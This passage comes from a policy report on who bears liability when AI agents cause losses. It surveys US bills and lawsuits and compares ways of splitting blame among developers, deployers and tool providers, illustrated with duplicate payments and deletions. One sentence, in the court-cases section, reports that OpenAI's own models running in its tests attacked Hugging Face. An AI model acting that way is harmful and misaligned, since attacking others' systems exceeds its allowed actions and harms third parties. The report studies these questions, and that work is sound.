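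In *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Wu (2026) writes that the CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the bill more narrowly, as a response to hacking incidents. If the bill covered every kind of harm, it would repeat the problem of one-sided liability. A model developer would have to pay for some duplicates that only a payment service could prevent, while the payment service would have no new reason to honour keys.

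Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act as S. 5051 in July 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The bill is unusual because it would give duties to companies that act as tool providers. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) explains that online platforms with at least 50 million American customers would have to offer an interface for agents that consumers choose. Agents would need the user's permission, which would be limited in scope and revocable. Withdrawing permission would stop new purchases but would not cancel old ones. However, a law that required a standard interface could also require it to accept keys and offer cancellation.

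Laws for the most advanced models mostly don't apply to tool providers and deployers. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It concerns catastrophes, such as harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a similar draft federal law that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. The framework behind it applies only to developers of very large models, and only if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Such laws don't cover a hotel whose booking system lacks idempotency keys or a company that leaves an agent's abandoned bookings in place.

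No federal law on liability for AI agents was in force in November 2026. Reports differ on whether the senators had formally introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026) says in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that they introduced it, whereas Dickinson Wright uses "announced". Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan support for AI legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain under a divided government.

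The courts may act sooner. A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws, arguing that the company can't escape the consequences by claiming that "an AI did it". Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, so that case may test whether a company's leader can be held personally responsible. Neither suit is likely to settle how to divide a loss between a developer, a deployer and a tool provider, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's own models, running in its own tests.

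In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court allowed a job applicant to argue that a hiring software vendor was liable for discrimination as the employer's agent, according to Dickinson Wright. The employer's use of the product did not automatically protect the vendor.

### Three schemes for dividing responsibility

Reed and colleagues would spread duties along the supply chain but keep the firm that uses the AI primarily responsible. They give three reasons why that firm may not know about a risk: a supplier keeps the information confidential, the supplier hasn't noticed the risk, or the risk arises only when several suppliers' products interact. A duplicate charge after a restart is an example of the third. The framework creates a new key on restart and the payment service accepts it, even though each may pass its own tests.

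The main objection to a duty shared by everyone is that it is hard to enforce. Each supplier can claim that another had more control, and a small deployer may be unable to pay for the investigation. Keeping the user primarily responsible gives the injured person an obvious party to pursue, but the user may then have to recover the money from suppliers whose contracts exclude liability. This arrangement also benefits suppliers, and Microsoft, which makes an agent framework and runs a cloud service, funded the research.

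*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) puts more of the responsibility on whoever assembles and runs the agent. It starts from a principle of Promise Theory, Burgess's account of how independent actors cooperate: "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent other than itself." A recipient can always decline what others offer, so it is responsible for what it accepts. The model can suggest a payment, but the software around it controls whether the payment is made. Users generally accept a tool's terms and use it at their own risk, and the provider is responsible only for serious bugs. The agent's owner has ultimate responsibility.

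This makes it clear who is responsible after a hard kill, since the deployer can't blame a model for proposing a booking that the deployer's own software made. It also encourages deployers to choose services that accept keys. But a deployer may have no alternative if every hotel in a town uses the same booking system. By the same principle, the booking system is responsible for accepting the second request, because it receives the request and could refuse it. Burgess assigns tools the responsibility for allowing access but puts the risk of using them on the agent's side. He accepts that tracing responsibility may be impractical in complex systems and that evidence of negligent policies could shift the blame.

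A more mathematical approach would calculate each party's share from *provenance records*, which show whose software produced each request, key and reply. The calculation could use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that Meir Friedenberg and Joseph Halpern applied to blame in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019). The method adds the parties' precautions one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much of the loss each precaution prevents.

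Suppose a €400 duplicate charge occurred when the service ignored idempotency keys and the framework saved none. Both precautions are needed to prevent it, so whichever is added second prevents the whole €400 and the first prevents nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each party's precaution prevents €200, so they share the loss equally.

Suppose a deletion cost €9,000 and either a provider's recovery period or a deployer's backup would have prevented it. Whichever precaution is counted first prevents the whole loss, so each party's share is €4,500. The split is equal again, although only one precaution was needed and the provider's may have cost far less. A calculation based only on prevented losses can't identify who could have prevented the loss most cheaply. Including each precaution's cost would help, but the parties would then dispute those figures too.

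### Proving whose safeguard was missing

In fault-based liability, the usual test of causation works badly when two safeguards are missing. A court normally asks whether the loss would have happened if the defendant had taken care. Suppose a payment service ignores idempotency keys and a framework never saves them. The service can truthfully argue that honouring keys would not have helped, because none would have survived the kill, and the framework developer can argue that saving them would not have helped, because the service would have ignored them. Applied strictly, the test holds neither liable, so neither has a reason to be the first to add its safeguard. Courts can avoid this by treating each omission as a cause when the two together explain the loss.

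The evidence may also be gone by the time a customer disputes a charge. A consumer may have 60 days after a statement to do so, but some payment services keep idempotency keys for only a day, or even 15 minutes. When the dispute arrives, the service may be unable to show whether two requests carried the same key. The framework's copy helps only if the framework developer stored it outside the killed process and the deployer kept it. The payment service and the deployer both need to keep a record of each key for longer than the service uses it to detect duplicates.

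An injured person may not be able to get the records, even when they are complete. The deployer usually has the agent's log, the tool provider has the record of effects, and a traveller who paid twice has only a card statement. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to disprove this. These rules apply only to losses the directive covers, so a company with a duplicate charge has to rely on ordinary court procedure and its contracts.

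National laws could extend the same idea to those losses by requiring each party to prove that it did its part to prevent them. The framework developer would have to show that it saved and reused the key, and the payment service would have to show that it honoured it. A party without records would have to pay, so keeping them would become part of taking care. Record-keeping might cost a small provider more than the occasional refund, and a deployer that has deleted its log could not expect the other two to reconstruct it.
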